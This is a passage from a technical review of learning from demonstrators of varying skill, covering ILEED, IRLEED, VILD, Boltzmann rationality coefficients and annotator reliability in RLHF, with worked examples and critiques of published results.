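| 100% | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.04 |

At the noisiest setting, ILEED combined the specialists into a policy much better than any of them, but it did not master all three rooms. The pre-trained policies earn 0.97 in Empty and 0.95 in Lava, so a policy that matched them there and earned nothing in Unlock would average 0.64. Beliaev and colleagues confirm that most of ILEED's failures were in Unlock.

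Once the specialists follow the good policy half the time outside their own rooms, ILEED falls below the best of them. The demonstrations have less noise for ILEED to correct, while imitation still has its usual losses. The number of abilities may also matter, since the embeddings had only two dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to describe three specialists who are poor outside their own rooms, with vectors 120 degrees apart, but not three who each have a skill of 1 in their own room and 0.5 elsewhere. This could be one reason ILEED's score did not rise between the 20% and 50% settings, even though the data improved.

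Beliaev and colleagues tested which part of the model mattered by removing the state embeddings in one version and the demonstrators' identities in another. They ran 20 trials of each.

| Good actions outside own room | Cloning | No state embeddings | No identities | Full ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

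At the noisiest setting, almost all of the gain disappears if the model lacks either demonstrator identities or state embeddings. Without identities, the model does about as well as cloning at every setting, as expected, because it treats all the demonstrators as identical. Without state embeddings, the model can only compare the specialists' average skills, which are probably similar.

Cloning's score of 0.10 is surprisingly low, given that a third of the demonstrators are skilled in each room. When Beliaev and colleagues tested the same three worlds separately, cloning averaged 0.64 with only one skilled demonstrator and nine random ones. The score may be low because a specialist soon leaves the room they are good at, while the others wander around in it and fill the recordings with random actions. The same small network also has to handle three worlds instead of one. The gap of 0.60 between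 cloning and ILEED may therefore depend heavily on this setup.

The setup also suits the model unusually well, because mistakes are uniformly random and each ability corresponds to a separate room. Beliaev and colleagues have not analysed how closely the estimated skills match the true ones when skill varies by state, so the higher reward is only indirect evidence that the embeddings separated the rooms correctly.

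### When the extra parameters pay

Letting skill vary by state had little room to help in ILEED's other three experiments. The grid-world demonstrators had constant skill by construction. The robot and chess data came from people, but each dataset covered one narrow task, either putting a nut on a rod or playing endgames with only kings and pawns. Someone who is better at one stage of such a task is probably better at the others too. Beliaev and colleagues say they held skill constant in all three experiments, but their chess settings list two-dimensional embeddings for positions and players, so it isn't entirely clear which version produced the chess results.

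The extra parameters for state-dependent skill are most useful when the demonstrators' ranking changes between recognisable kinds of state and at least one demonstrator is competent in each kind. If everyone struggles in the same states but the ranking stays the same, one constant skill estimate per demonstrator is enough to identify the right people to follow.

Keeping each demonstrator's skill constant also lets evidence from one state inform the estimate in another. A driver who chose well at 100 easy junctions keeps a high weight at a difficult one where the drivers disagree. A model with flexible embeddings can instead explain the disagreement by giving that driver a low skill at that junction alone. Each estimate then depends on fewer recordings, and a wrong policy can more easily reach a high likelihood. Pan and colleagues keep one skill per demonstrator and add a shared score for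 each state–action pair, so their model can't describe specialists.

A simpler option exists when the kind of state each recording belongs to is already known. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) applies ILEED's mixture to language models that learn from annotators' answers to multiple-choice questions. When the training data combine several sets of questions, it gives each annotator a separate skill for each set. This is equivalent to fixing f(s) in advance, with a 1 in the position of the current question set and zeros elsewhere, so there is no embedding to learn. However, an annotator's answers on one set aren't used as evidence of their skill on another.

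Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this with three simulated annotators and three sets of questions. Their method was more accurate than ordinary training, which ignores who gave each answer, in all 27 combinations of model size, skill pattern and type of error. The largest gap, 60.4% against 48.7%, came when each set had only one reliable annotator. These results show that knowing who answered helps, but not that separate skills are necessary, because the comparison did not include a version with one skill per annotator.

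### Rationality that depends on the question

The same problem arises when people compare behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person (often called a teacher) sees two trajectories and picks the better one. The learner fits a reward to many such choices and then trains a policy on that reward. The usual error model is a Boltzmann rule with a rationality coefficient β, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, make this coefficient a function of the question. Teacher i prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

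exp(β_i(τ₁, τ₂) r(τ₁)) / [exp(β_i(τ₁, τ₂) r(τ₁)) + exp(β_i(τ₁, τ₂) r(τ₂))],

where r(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory.

In the simulations, β_i is a bell-shaped function over pairs of trajectories. It equals 1 at the centre of teacher i's speciality and falls towards zero with distance from it, so it is high only when both trajectories lie close to that speciality. If each trajectory belongs to a different teacher's speciality, β_i can be low for every teacher, and no teacher is reliable on that question.

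Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this with four artificial teachers and an existing learning algorithm called PEBBLE. Sending each question to the teacher with the highest β, instead of to a random teacher, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 in a simulated walking task. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the reward rose from 396 to 756, although the standard deviations over five runs were above 330. Asking only about pairs of similar trajectories raised the walking reward further, to 950, but lowered the balancing reward to 580, possibly because such questions were often uninformative.

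The algorithm chose teachers using their true β instead of estimating these coefficients. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this would not be possible with real people. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing each teacher's speciality, but does not test whether a learner could discover it from the teacher's answers.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) estimates such coefficients from human choices. It uses a separate β for each combination of teacher and topic, and fits these jointly with the reward by maximum likelihood. The data are 42,306 comparisons of language-model answers from the public PRISM collection. Annotators are sorted into 14 groups rather than treated individually, and questions into 22 topics, which makes 308 combinations with an average of about 110 training comparisons each. The paper mistakenly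 describes Daniels-Koch and Freedman's β as constant across contexts.

Multiplying every β by the same number and dividing the reward by it leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model needs a fixed scale. Liu and colleagues set β to 1 for all 14 groups in the first topic. Fixing one group's coefficient would normally be enough, and fixing all of them also assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that topic. If they aren't, the error can distort both the reward and the coefficients for the other topics. The methods they compare differ in how they select questions and groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much letting β vary by topic helps.

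The idea has since become more common in work on human feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics of RLHF, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) call a single fixed β per annotator restrictive because the same person may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes systems that adjust β to the estimated difficulty of a question, using signals such as clicks and the time an annotator spends on it. These signals are separate from the annotator's choices, so the learner doesn't have to infer both the better response and the annotator's reliability from the choices alone.

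## Skill as a rationality coefficient in inverse reinforcement learning

ILEED's discrete model makes all mistakes equally likely, so a driver who departs from the shared policy is as likely to make a disastrous turn as a slightly slow one. Models built on the Boltzmann rule make worse mistakes less likely. These models require a value for each action, so most of them belong to inverse reinforcement learning.

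### Cheap and costly mistakes

Written out in full, the Boltzmann rule gives action a in state s the probability

P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s,a′)),

where Q(s,a) is, as before, the action's value and β the rationality coefficient. The odds between two actions depend only on β times the difference in their values.

Suppose three roads lead home, and two of them are one minute and three minutes slower than the best. If each extra minute reduces a road's value by one unit, the rule gives the choices in the table below. The middle row shows a uniform mixture with the same share of correct choices as the Boltzmann driver with β = 1.

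| | Fastest road | One minute slower | Three minutes slower | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 22 seconds |
| Uniform mixture | 70.5% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 35 seconds |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 8 seconds |

The drivers in the first two rows are wrong equally often, but the Boltzmann driver's mistakes are mostly small. Doubling β more than halves the frequency of the small mistake and nearly eliminates the large one.

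Suppose two people choose between the same two options, and one picks the better option 88% of the time and the other 62%. Their log-odds of choosing it are log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 and log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. Each of these equals the person's β times the difference in value between the options. That difference is the same for both people, so the first person's β is about four times the second's. The choices don't determine either β on its own, because the difference in value is unknown.

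The two error models make different predictions about other states. If the stakes double, the Boltzmann rule predicts that these two people will choose the better option 98% and 73% of the time. A uniform mixture with constant skill still predicts 88% and 62%, as long as the best policy always takes the better option.

With three or more actions, the models can differ within a single state. Suppose the shared policy is a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 and takes three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A demonstrator with coefficient β then takes each action with a probability proportional to the shared probability raised to the power β. For β = 0.5, the probabilities are the square roots of the shared ones, rescaled to sum to one: (0.52, 0.28, 0.20).

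No uniform mixture of this policy gives those numbers, because mixing in random actions shrinks every gap between two probabilities by the same factor and leaves the ratio between the gaps unchanged. The gaps are 0.5 and 0.1 in the shared policy, a ratio of five to one, and about 0.24 and 0.08 in the demonstrator's policy, a ratio of three to one. For the same reason, no other shared policy would let uniform mixtures describe both a person with β = 1 and a person with β = 0.5 in this state.

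With two actions, a mixture of the shared policy and uniformly random actions can match the Boltzmann rule in any one state, but it needs a different skill ρ in each. If the shared policy takes the better action 90% of the time, a person with β = 0.5 takes it 75% of the time, which corresponds to ρ = 0.63. If the shared policy takes it 60% of the time, the same person takes it 55% of the time, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5. ILEED would therefore need its state-dependent version to describe a person whose β is constant.

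### Soft values

The value of an action depends on what the demonstrator does afterwards, and there are two common ways to define it. One is to assume perfect behaviour from the next step on. The demonstrator may then make a mistake now but evaluates each action as though no mistakes will follow. The other is the soft value recursion, which Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić use and which is also the basis of IRLEED:

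Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s,a)).

Here r is the reward, γ is a discount factor slightly below one that makes later rewards count less, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The learner starts with arbitrary values and applies the two equations repeatedly until the values stop changing. The demonstrator's policy is then exp(β(Q − V)), which is again the Boltzmann rule.

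V(s) is a softened maximum. For two actions worth 1 and 0, it equals 1.31 at β = 1 and 1.02 at β = 3, and it approaches the true maximum of 1 as β grows. It exceeds the maximum because it adds a bonus for randomness to the average value of the actions the demonstrator takes. The bonus is 1/β times the entropy of the choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is.

This bonus affects which route a demonstrator prefers. Suppose a narrow path leaves one safe action and one fatal one, while a wide path leaves two equally safe actions. The wide path is worth about log(2)/β more, which is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 10. In this model, an unskilled person accepts a longer detour than a skilled one to reach a state with many acceptable actions. The detour results from the reward for randomness and not from the person anticipating their own mistakes, although it looks like sensible caution.

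Multiplying both equations in the recursion by β shows that a person with coefficient β and reward r behaves exactly like a person with coefficient 1 and reward β × r.

### Estimating one person's reward and skill

Inverse reinforcement learning first used the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the learner starts with a prior probability for every possible reward and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward. Rescaling the results gives the posterior, which shows how plausible each reward is given the recordings. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to Ramachandran and Amir (2007).

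Because the posterior has no simple formula, that early method explored it with a Markov chain. It repeatedly proposed a new reward, worked out the best behaviour under it and used the resulting values to decide whether to accept it. Working out the best behaviour takes a lot of computation, and a run may have to do it thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and their co-authors instead have the chain propose action values and calculate the reward from them, which takes much less computation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) also starts from action values but replaces the Markov chain with a faster approximation, which can learn from the raw images of two Atari games. Both methods still take β as given and infer only the reward.

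Carreno-Medrano and colleagues infer β as well. Their posterior covers pairs of a reward and a skill:

P(θ, β | recordings) ∝ P(recordings | θ, β) P(θ, β).

A small example shows why it helps to infer both aim and skill. Suppose a driver can take a fast road through a restricted zone or a slow road around it. The driver wants either to save time or to respect the zone. A skilled driver chooses the road that suits the aim 95% of the time, and an unskilled driver does so 60% of the time. Each of the four combinations of aim and skill starts with a probability of 25%. In ten trips, the driver takes the fast road six times.

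| Aim | Skill | Probability after ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Save time | Unskilled | 69.0% |
| Respect the zone | Unskilled | 30.7% |
| Save time | Skilled | 0.3% |
| Respect the zone | Skilled | Below 0.001% |

The learner assigns a probability close to 1 to the driver being unskilled, but the aim remains uncertain. If the learner had wrongly assumed from the start that the driver was skilled, it would have treated six trips out of ten as strong evidence and assigned a probability of 99.7% to the aim being to save time.

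Carreno-Medrano and colleagues applied the same calculation to simulated people steering a robot across a map with roads, slow areas, busy areas and areas to avoid. The reward is a weighted sum of five features, such as path length and whether the robot is on a preferred road. Their first method uses a finite set of hypotheses, each pairing a set of weights with one of six skill levels, which correspond to values of β from 100 down to 0.1. Five values for each weight give 3,124 combinations, excluding the one where all weights are zero. Pairing all of these with the six skill levels would give more than 18,000 hypotheses, so they sampled between 5 and 20 sets of weights, for at most 120 hypotheses. After each trajectory, the method multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the likelihood of that trajectory under that hypothesis and rescales.

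This is quick, but the true person may not resemble any hypothesis on the grid. Their second method therefore searches a much finer grid with a Markov chain adapted from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. Pick random weights and a random skill, and compute the soft values they imply.
2. Move to a neighbouring set of weights and a neighbouring skill, and compute the soft values there.
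3. Calculate the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. Accept the move if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Repeat, up to 1,000 times in their experiments, and average the values visited.

The chain sometimes accepts a worse position, so it can leave a region that fits well only compared with its surroundings. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used a bell-shaped prior on the temperature 1/β, centred at about 5, which they classify as low expertise. With few recordings, this prior pulls the estimate towards low skill.

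Both methods study one person at a time. A person who consistently pursues one aim from many starting points fits a high β, unlike an erratic person, so the methods don't need agreement between demonstrators. But they also can't use what they learn about one person's reward to help estimate the next person's. This is reasonable if people want different things, but it wastes data if they all attempt the same task. How accurately the two methods recover skill is covered later, with the other recovery tests.

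### A shared reward with individual biases

IRLEED, which Beliaev and Pedarsani presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025, applies the Boltzmann rule to many demonstrators with a common reward. In its basic form, a list of features f(s,a) describes each state and action, and the shared reward is the weighted sum θ·f(s,a). Demonstrator i acts on a slightly different reward,

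r_i(s,a) = (θ + ε_i)·f(s,a),

and follows the soft Boltzmann policy for that reward with coefficient β_i. The reward bias ε_i describes how the person's goals differ from the shared ones, and β_i describes how reliably the person pursues those goals. Beliaev and Pedarsani call a small bias accuracy and a high coefficient precision.

Skill therefore has two parts in this model, β and the bias ε. The driver who always takes the coast road has a high β and a large ε, while a driver who wants the fastest route but often misses the turn has a low β and no bias. A model with only β would have to assign both a low β, as if both were careless.

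A bias can also represent inattention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives a demonstrator a separate rationality value for each feature, since a person may watch the robot's speed closely and forget about its distance from a table. A feature with weight θ_j and rationality β_j enters the likelihood only as the product β_j θ_j, so ignoring a feature is equivalent to adding a bias of (β_j − 1)θ_j to its weight. From ordinary demonstrations alone, the learner can't distinguish a person who overlooked the table from one who didn't care about it. In the paper's method, the learner asks for further demonstrations in which the person attends to particular features, and it assigns those features a high rationality in advance.

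### The three gradients

IRLEED looks for the θ, ε_i and β_i that maximise the joint likelihood of all the recordings. Let d_i be the average feature totals in demonstrator i's recordings minus the totals that the current model of that demonstrator predicts. In a grid world where each cell is a feature, d_i shows which cells the person visited more or less often than expected. The gradients are

∂L/∂θ = Σ_i β_i d_i,

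∂L/∂ε_i = β_i d_i,

∂L/∂β_i = (θ + ε_i)·d_i.

The gradient step for θ raises the shared reward of features that demonstrators encounter more often than predicted, weighting each demonstrator by β. If two demonstrators with β = 2 and β = 0.5 both visit a cell 0.1 times more per trajectory than predicted, the first contributes four times as much to the gradient.

The gradient for ε_i uses only person i's data. It adjusts that person's own reward until each feature appears as often in the model's behavior as in that person's recordings.

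The gradient for β_i is the total reward of the person's recordings minus the total the model predicts, both calculated with that person's own biased reward. If the recordings earn 9 and the model predicts 10, the gradient is −1 and β_i falls, because the person pursues those goals less well than predicted. Since the reward includes the person's bias, someone who consistently pursues the wrong goal can keep a high β_i. That person's recordings then strongly influence θ until ε_i accounts for the bias.

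Each update requires the current policy of every demonstrator, so the learner must solve the task once per person. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the special case in which every β_i is 1 and every ε_i is zero, solves it once for everyone. It chooses a policy whose feature totals match the average of all the recordings. Because the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the policy earns exactly the average of what the demonstrators earned, as Beliaev and Pedarsani prove for equal numbers of trajectories. This limit applies to the soft policy, which reproduces the demonstrators' randomness along with their goals. A program that always took the best action under the recovered reward could often exceed it when the mistakes are noise.

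### Why the bias needs a penalty

The likelihood alone can't separate the shared reward from the biases. By the property of the soft recursion noted above, a demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the product β_i(θ + ε_i). For any θ, each demonstrator's ε_i can be chosen so that this product best fits their behaviour. Every θ can therefore achieve the maximum likelihood, including the true reward and a reward of zero everywhere.

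Beliaev and Pedarsani recognise that the model could learn a shared reward of zero and a completely different reward for each person. In the neural-network version, they add an ℓ2 penalty, which grows with the square of each network's bias output. Among explanations that fit the recordings, this penalty favours those with small biases.

The strength of the penalty determines what θ represents. If the penalty is weak and each β is held fixed, the learner fits each demonstrator's reward almost exactly, and θ is the unweighted average of those rewards because that minimizes the squared biases. A very strong penalty shrinks all the biases to zero, so the demonstrators differ only in β. Because the overall scale of β is undetermined, the learner can also reduce the penalty by shrinking θ and all the biases together while raising every β, so starting values and training time probably affect the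 result too.

Averaging rewards works well when the biases are independent and point in different directions. The average of five such biases is typically 45% as large as one of them, and the average of 20 is 22% as large. Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares, so all of it remains in θ.

Training also favours a shared explanation, because the gradient for θ is the sum of the gradients for all the ε_i. Whatever the demonstrators have in common therefore moves θ faster than it moves any individual bias. If there are five identical demonstrators, and θ and every ε_i start at zero and have the same step size, θ ends up with five sixths of the demonstrators' reward and each ε_i with one sixth.

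Beliaev and Pedarsani describe the penalty only for the neural-network version, so the grid-world version had to rely largely on this effect. In the grid world, they trained θ until it converged, then updated ε and β, and ran this cycle twice. If they had also updated ε and β until every d_i was zero, the gradient for θ would also have been zero, and θ would have stayed at the ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solution. Any improvement therefore seems to depend on stopping those updates early. The published description gives a convergence test only for θ.

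### The version built on inverse soft-Q learning

Solving the task again for every demonstrator and every update is impractical in large environments, so for these Beliaev and Pedarsani built IRLEED on inverse soft-Q learning, the method behind IQ-Learn. This method trains one network to estimate Q, which determines both the policy and the reward. The policy comes from the Boltzmann rule, and the reward of an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state. The learner therefore doesn't need to alternate between guessing a reward and solving for behaviour, and it can train from recordings alone.

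IRLEED adds a coefficient β_i and a second network ε_i(s,a) for each demonstrator, whose policy becomes

π_i(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i(Q(s,a) + α ε_i(s,a))).

The scaling factor α was 0.01 in the learner, and the bias networks' learning rate was a tenth of the main network's. Like the ℓ2 penalty, both choices make the biases less likely to dominate.

The bias now applies to action values instead of rewards, which changes what it can express compactly. A single preference for the coast, expressed as a reward bias, influences every junction on the way there because the recursion carries it backwards. If the bias is on Q, the network has to learn the resulting preference at each junction.

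### Does IRLEED contain ILEED?

Beliaev and Pedarsani state that IRLEED becomes ILEED if no demonstrator has a reward bias and the learner ignores how actions lead to new states, but this is false for ILEED as Beliaev, Shih and their co-authors published it. Under these conditions, the value of an action is its reward, and IRLEED gives demonstrator i a policy proportional to the shared policy raised to the power β_i. For discrete actions, ILEED instead mixes the shared policy with uniform noise. The earlier example, in which (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), shows that these are different models.

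The two models agree, for example, when every state has one right action and all the wrong ones are worse by the same amount. Both then give the right action a fixed probability and divide the rest equally among the wrong ones.

For continuous actions, the claim is nearly right. Raising a Gaussian to the power β and rescaling it gives another Gaussian with the same mean and its variance divided by β. Beliaev and colleagues describe the same change for ILEED, with ρ in place of β. The match is exact for a single Gaussian but not for a mixture. Suppose the shared policy has two well-separated Gaussians of equal width, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For β = 0.5, both methods widen the Gaussians, but the Boltzmann rule also changes the weights to about 0.67 and 0.33, while ILEED leaves them unchanged.

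The claim may also apply to the version of ILEED that Beliaev and Pedarsani used as a baseline, which seems to have used a Boltzmann rule. If it did, their comparisons show what biases and dynamics add to a Boltzmann model, but are weaker evidence of how uniform noise compares with Boltzmann noise.

### The grid-world results

Beliaev and Pedarsani compared IRLEED with ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in a small grid world with three terminal corners. They created 121 settings by combining 11 levels of precision with 11 levels of accuracy. For each setting, they generated five demonstrators from IRLEED's own model and recorded 40 trajectories from each. They repeated this with 100 random seeds. They drew each demonstrator's β from a uniform distribution between zero and an upper limit, which ranged from 0.4 to 5. The biases were random for every cell, with a standard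 deviation that ranged from zero in the most accurate settings to 0.5.

On average, the policy from IRLEED earned 30.3% more reward. The gain grew with the biases, especially when β was high. In one plotted setting, the demonstrators visited the top left corner more than the true reward justified. The ordinary method overestimated the reward there, and IRLEED corrected most of the error.

This pattern suggests that ε contributes more to the gain than β does. If weighting people by β were the main advantage, the gains should be large when demonstrators are noisy but unbiased. Noise probably does less harm because it partly cancels when the learner pools the recordings. Reliable demonstrators with biased rewards are harder to pool, since someone who slightly overvalues one corner may go there nearly every time. The pooled visits then show how many people favour each corner but not how small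 their preferences were.

The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it includes no version with only ε or only β. The biases also average to zero across demonstrators by construction, which makes a shared reward easiest to recover.

### Results in control tasks

In their Cartpole and Lunar Lander tests, Beliaev and Pedarsani built each demonstrator by adding a random network's output to trained action values and choosing actions with the Boltzmann rule, so these data also match IRLEED's error model. In the settings without noise, the demonstrators always took the action with the highest altered value. The table shows average returns in Lunar Lander, as fractions of the best demonstrator's return, when the methods learned from recordings alone.

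| Demonstrators | IQ-Learn | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Noisy only | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED has the highest score in every imperfect setting and loses almost nothing when all the demonstrators are good. Its lead over IQ-Learn is 0.13 with noise alone, 0.15 with bias alone and 0.53 with both. The noise seems to matter as much as the bias here, unlike in the grid world. Neither experiment tests a version of IRLEED with only one of its two additions.

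IRLEED scored 1.34 on the worst data, but its return there was only about 229, compared with about 271 in the clean setting. The score is high because it is relative to the best demonstrator, whose return was 171 on the worst data and 277 in the clean setting. IRLEED recovered much, but not all, of the return lost to noise and bias.

In Cartpole, IRLEED scored 1.56 with noisy and biased demonstrators, against 1.38 for ILEED and 0.96 for IQ-Learn. With biased demonstrators and no noise, IRLEED and ILEED both scored 1.05 at the published precision, although Beliaev and Pedarsani say that IRLEED outperforms ILEED in all three imperfect settings of both tasks.

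When IRLEED and IQ-Learn could also practise in the simulator, IRLEED again did better in the imperfect settings, averaging 1.28 against IQ-Learn's 0.68 in Lunar Lander and 1.55 against 0.97 in Cartpole when the demonstrators were both noisy and biased. None of these averages comes with a measure of spread.

### Atari games and a hopping robot

The Atari experiment is the only one with human demonstrators. The trained program and the skilled people each supplied five trajectories in Space Invaders and ten in Qbert. All methods learned from recordings alone. The table shows average scores over five seeds.

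| Training data | Space Invaders: IQ-Learn / IRLEED | Qbert: IQ-Learn / IRLEED |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 754 / 768 | 8,092 / 8,049 |
| People only | 179 / 123 | 809 / 1,087 |
| Both | 755 / 910 | 8,182 / 9,336 |

Adding the human games barely changed IQ-Learn's performance but improved IRLEED's by 18% in Space Invaders and 16% in Qbert. With only the program's games, the two methods performed almost equally, as expected when there is no second source to distinguish. With both sources, IRLEED's lead in each game was more than twice the standard deviation across seeds. Beliaev and Pedarsani report that IRLEED outperformed ILEED by 41% on the combined data, the average of a 13% gain in Space Invaders and a 69% gain in Qbert.

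This experiment probably did not measure skill. The people played better than the program, averaging 1,801 points against 1,285 in Space Invaders and 17,340 against 14,760 in Qbert, but their recordings were harder to use because of the different colours and sampling rate. IRLEED's extra parameters probably compensated for these differences, which is useful, but a low β for the human source would not have meant that the people played badly. The learned policies scored well below both sources.

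Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. The data came from three stages of training, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. Each source supplied one trajectory according to the main text, but according to the appendix each supplied 1,000 state–action pairs, in some cases from more than one trajectory. Here IRLEED attached the bias networks to the policy and left the value network unchanged.

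Over 15 runs, IRLEED learned a better policy from the combined data than IQ-Learn did, but neither matched training on the best source alone. A user who could identify the expert would therefore do better to discard the other two sources. Hopper tests the error model more severely than Cartpole or Lunar Lander because the mistakes in its data come from partly trained policies and weren't generated by the Boltzmann rule. But its three sources differ so much in quality that good ones are easy to tell from bad.

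### When the demonstrators share a blind spot

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) argue that maximum likelihood methods of this kind tend to give a high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, even if the best policy does something else. They prove that a maximum entropy method with a fixed β for each demonstrator can keep a constant error even on data from which their own method recovers the reward almost perfectly.

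Their alternative starts from a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. It rules out every reward under which some demonstrator would exceed that limit, then picks the remaining reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be poor. This requires no model of how people make mistakes, but someone has to supply the limits.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. They measured error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the recovered reward, so zero is ideal. In one test, each demonstrator knew only one portal, ignored the others, and otherwise behaved perfectly. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the maximum entropy method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, while that of their method fell from 0.389 to 0.043. When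 later demonstrators knew more portals than earlier ones, the maximum entropy method improved more, from 0.594 to 0.330, but their method reached 0.002.

A similar test used a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The reward from the maximum entropy method scored the right answer above a nearly right one only 32% of the time, worse than chance. The reward from Kim and colleagues' method did so 70% of the time.

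These experiments did not include IRLEED. In the grid, the maximum entropy method used β = 1 for every demonstrator and had no reward biases, so it amounted to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on pooled data. Estimating β would probably have made little difference in the test with one portal per person, because all the demonstrators were about equally skilled.

Reward biases could model the demonstrators' ignorance as a dislike of the portals they don't know. But with 20 demonstrators, 19 would appear to dislike any given portal, so averaging their rewards would leave 95% of that dislike in θ, even though every portal has a demonstrator who uses it correctly.

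## Skill inferred through hidden intentions or hidden quality labels

VILD and LEOS-IL each add a hidden variable to every recorded step, which is the action the demonstrator meant to take in VILD and a label marking the step as good or bad in LEOS-IL. The learner estimates these variables together with each demonstrator's skill. Both systems then train a policy by trial and error, so they need a simulator as well as the recordings.

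### Intended and executed actions

Suppose a robot operator wants to turn a joint by 10 degrees but turns it by 14. VILD treats this as a good intention that the operator executed poorly. In state s, every demonstrator draws an intended action a from the same optimal policy π*(a|s). Demonstrator i then executes an action u, drawn from a noise distribution p(u|s, a, i). The next state depends on u, and the recordings contain only s, u and i. The probability of the executed action is therefore

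P(u | s, i) = ∫ π*(a|s) p(u|s, a, i) da.

The integral adds up all the intentions that could have led to u, each weighted by its probability. In practice, Tangkaratt and colleagues use Gaussian noise centred on the intended action, with a variance c_i for each demonstrator, where a lower c_i means higher skill.

If the optimal policy is a Gaussian with variance v, the executed actions have variance v + c_i in VILD and v/ρ_i in ILEED. Suppose v is 0.01 when placing a nut on a rod and 1 when moving the arm through free space. A person with ρ = 0.5 has variances of 0.02 and 2 in ILEED, so their hand becomes steadier when the task requires precision. A person with c = 1 has variances of 1.01 and 2 in VILD, which seems closer to how a shaky hand behaves.

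Only the sum v + c_i affects the recordings. From the recordings, one can estimate how much noisier one person is than another, but not how much noise everyone shares, because shared noise has the same effect on them as a less precise policy.

### Two integrals and two bounds

To avoid the compounding errors of supervised learning, VILD learns a reward r and gives a trajectory by demonstrator i the probability

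(1/Z) p(i) p(s_1) Π_t p(s_(t+1) | s_t, u_t) ∫ exp(r(s_t, a)) p(u_t | s_t, a, i) da,

where Z makes all the probabilities sum to one. Apart from constants, the average log-likelihood is f − g. Here f averages the logarithms of the integrals over the recordings, and g = log Z.

Neither term has a simple formula. To compute f, the learner must integrate over all possible intentions at every recorded step. If an action consists of six numbers, a grid with only ten values for each contains a million intentions. Z is harder to compute because it covers every possible sequence of states, intentions and executed actions, and depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

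VILD replaces both integrals with variational bounds, which turn them into optimisation problems. For f, it trains a network q(a|s, u, i) to guess the intention behind each recorded action. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so f is at least

F = E[Σ_t (E_q[r(s_t, a) + log p(u_t|s_t, a, i)] + H(q))],

where H(q) is the entropy of the guess. The two are equal when q is proportional to exp(r) × p(u|s, a, i), which is the answer Bayes' rule gives.

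In the example of the joint, suppose the current reward is highest at 10 degrees and falls by (a − 10)²/2 at any other angle a. If the operator who turned the joint by 14 degrees has a noise variance of 0.25, the best guess for the intended angle is 13.2 degrees. If the variance is 4, the best guess is 10.8 degrees. The learner therefore stays close to a skilled person's recorded action but moves a less skilled person's action most of the way to the angle with the highest reward.

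The second bound, G, is the total reward a policy earns plus an entropy bonus. Its maximum over all policies is g, so finding g is a reinforcement learning problem. Since g has a minus sign in the likelihood, the learner solves

max over r, c and q, min over the policy, of F − G.

F is never above f and G is never above g, so F − G can be too high or too low until the guesses and the policy are well trained.

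### A shortcut in the noise

Tangkaratt and colleagues add almost no noise to the policy's actions during training (a variance of 10⁻⁸), so that reinforcement learning produces a policy without the demonstrators' errors. Strictly, the added noise should match each demonstrator's, because Z describes noisy demonstrators.

This shortcut cancels the term that normally stops a variance from growing, so the learner could explain every mistake with an enormous c_i. The method therefore adds a penalty on large variances, the same term that would have remained if the policy had practised with the demonstrators' noise. With the penalty, the best c_i is nearly the average squared distance between a person's executed actions and inferred intentions. The penalty does not prevent a variance from shrinking to zero, which can happen when a person has given few recordings.

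### Alternating with reinforcement learning

Before the main loop, VILD trains the guessing network for 1,000 steps to copy the recorded actions, which amounts to assuming that everyone did what they intended. It then repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store what happens.
2. Improve the guesses about the demonstrators' intentions.
3. Update each demonstrator's noise variance.
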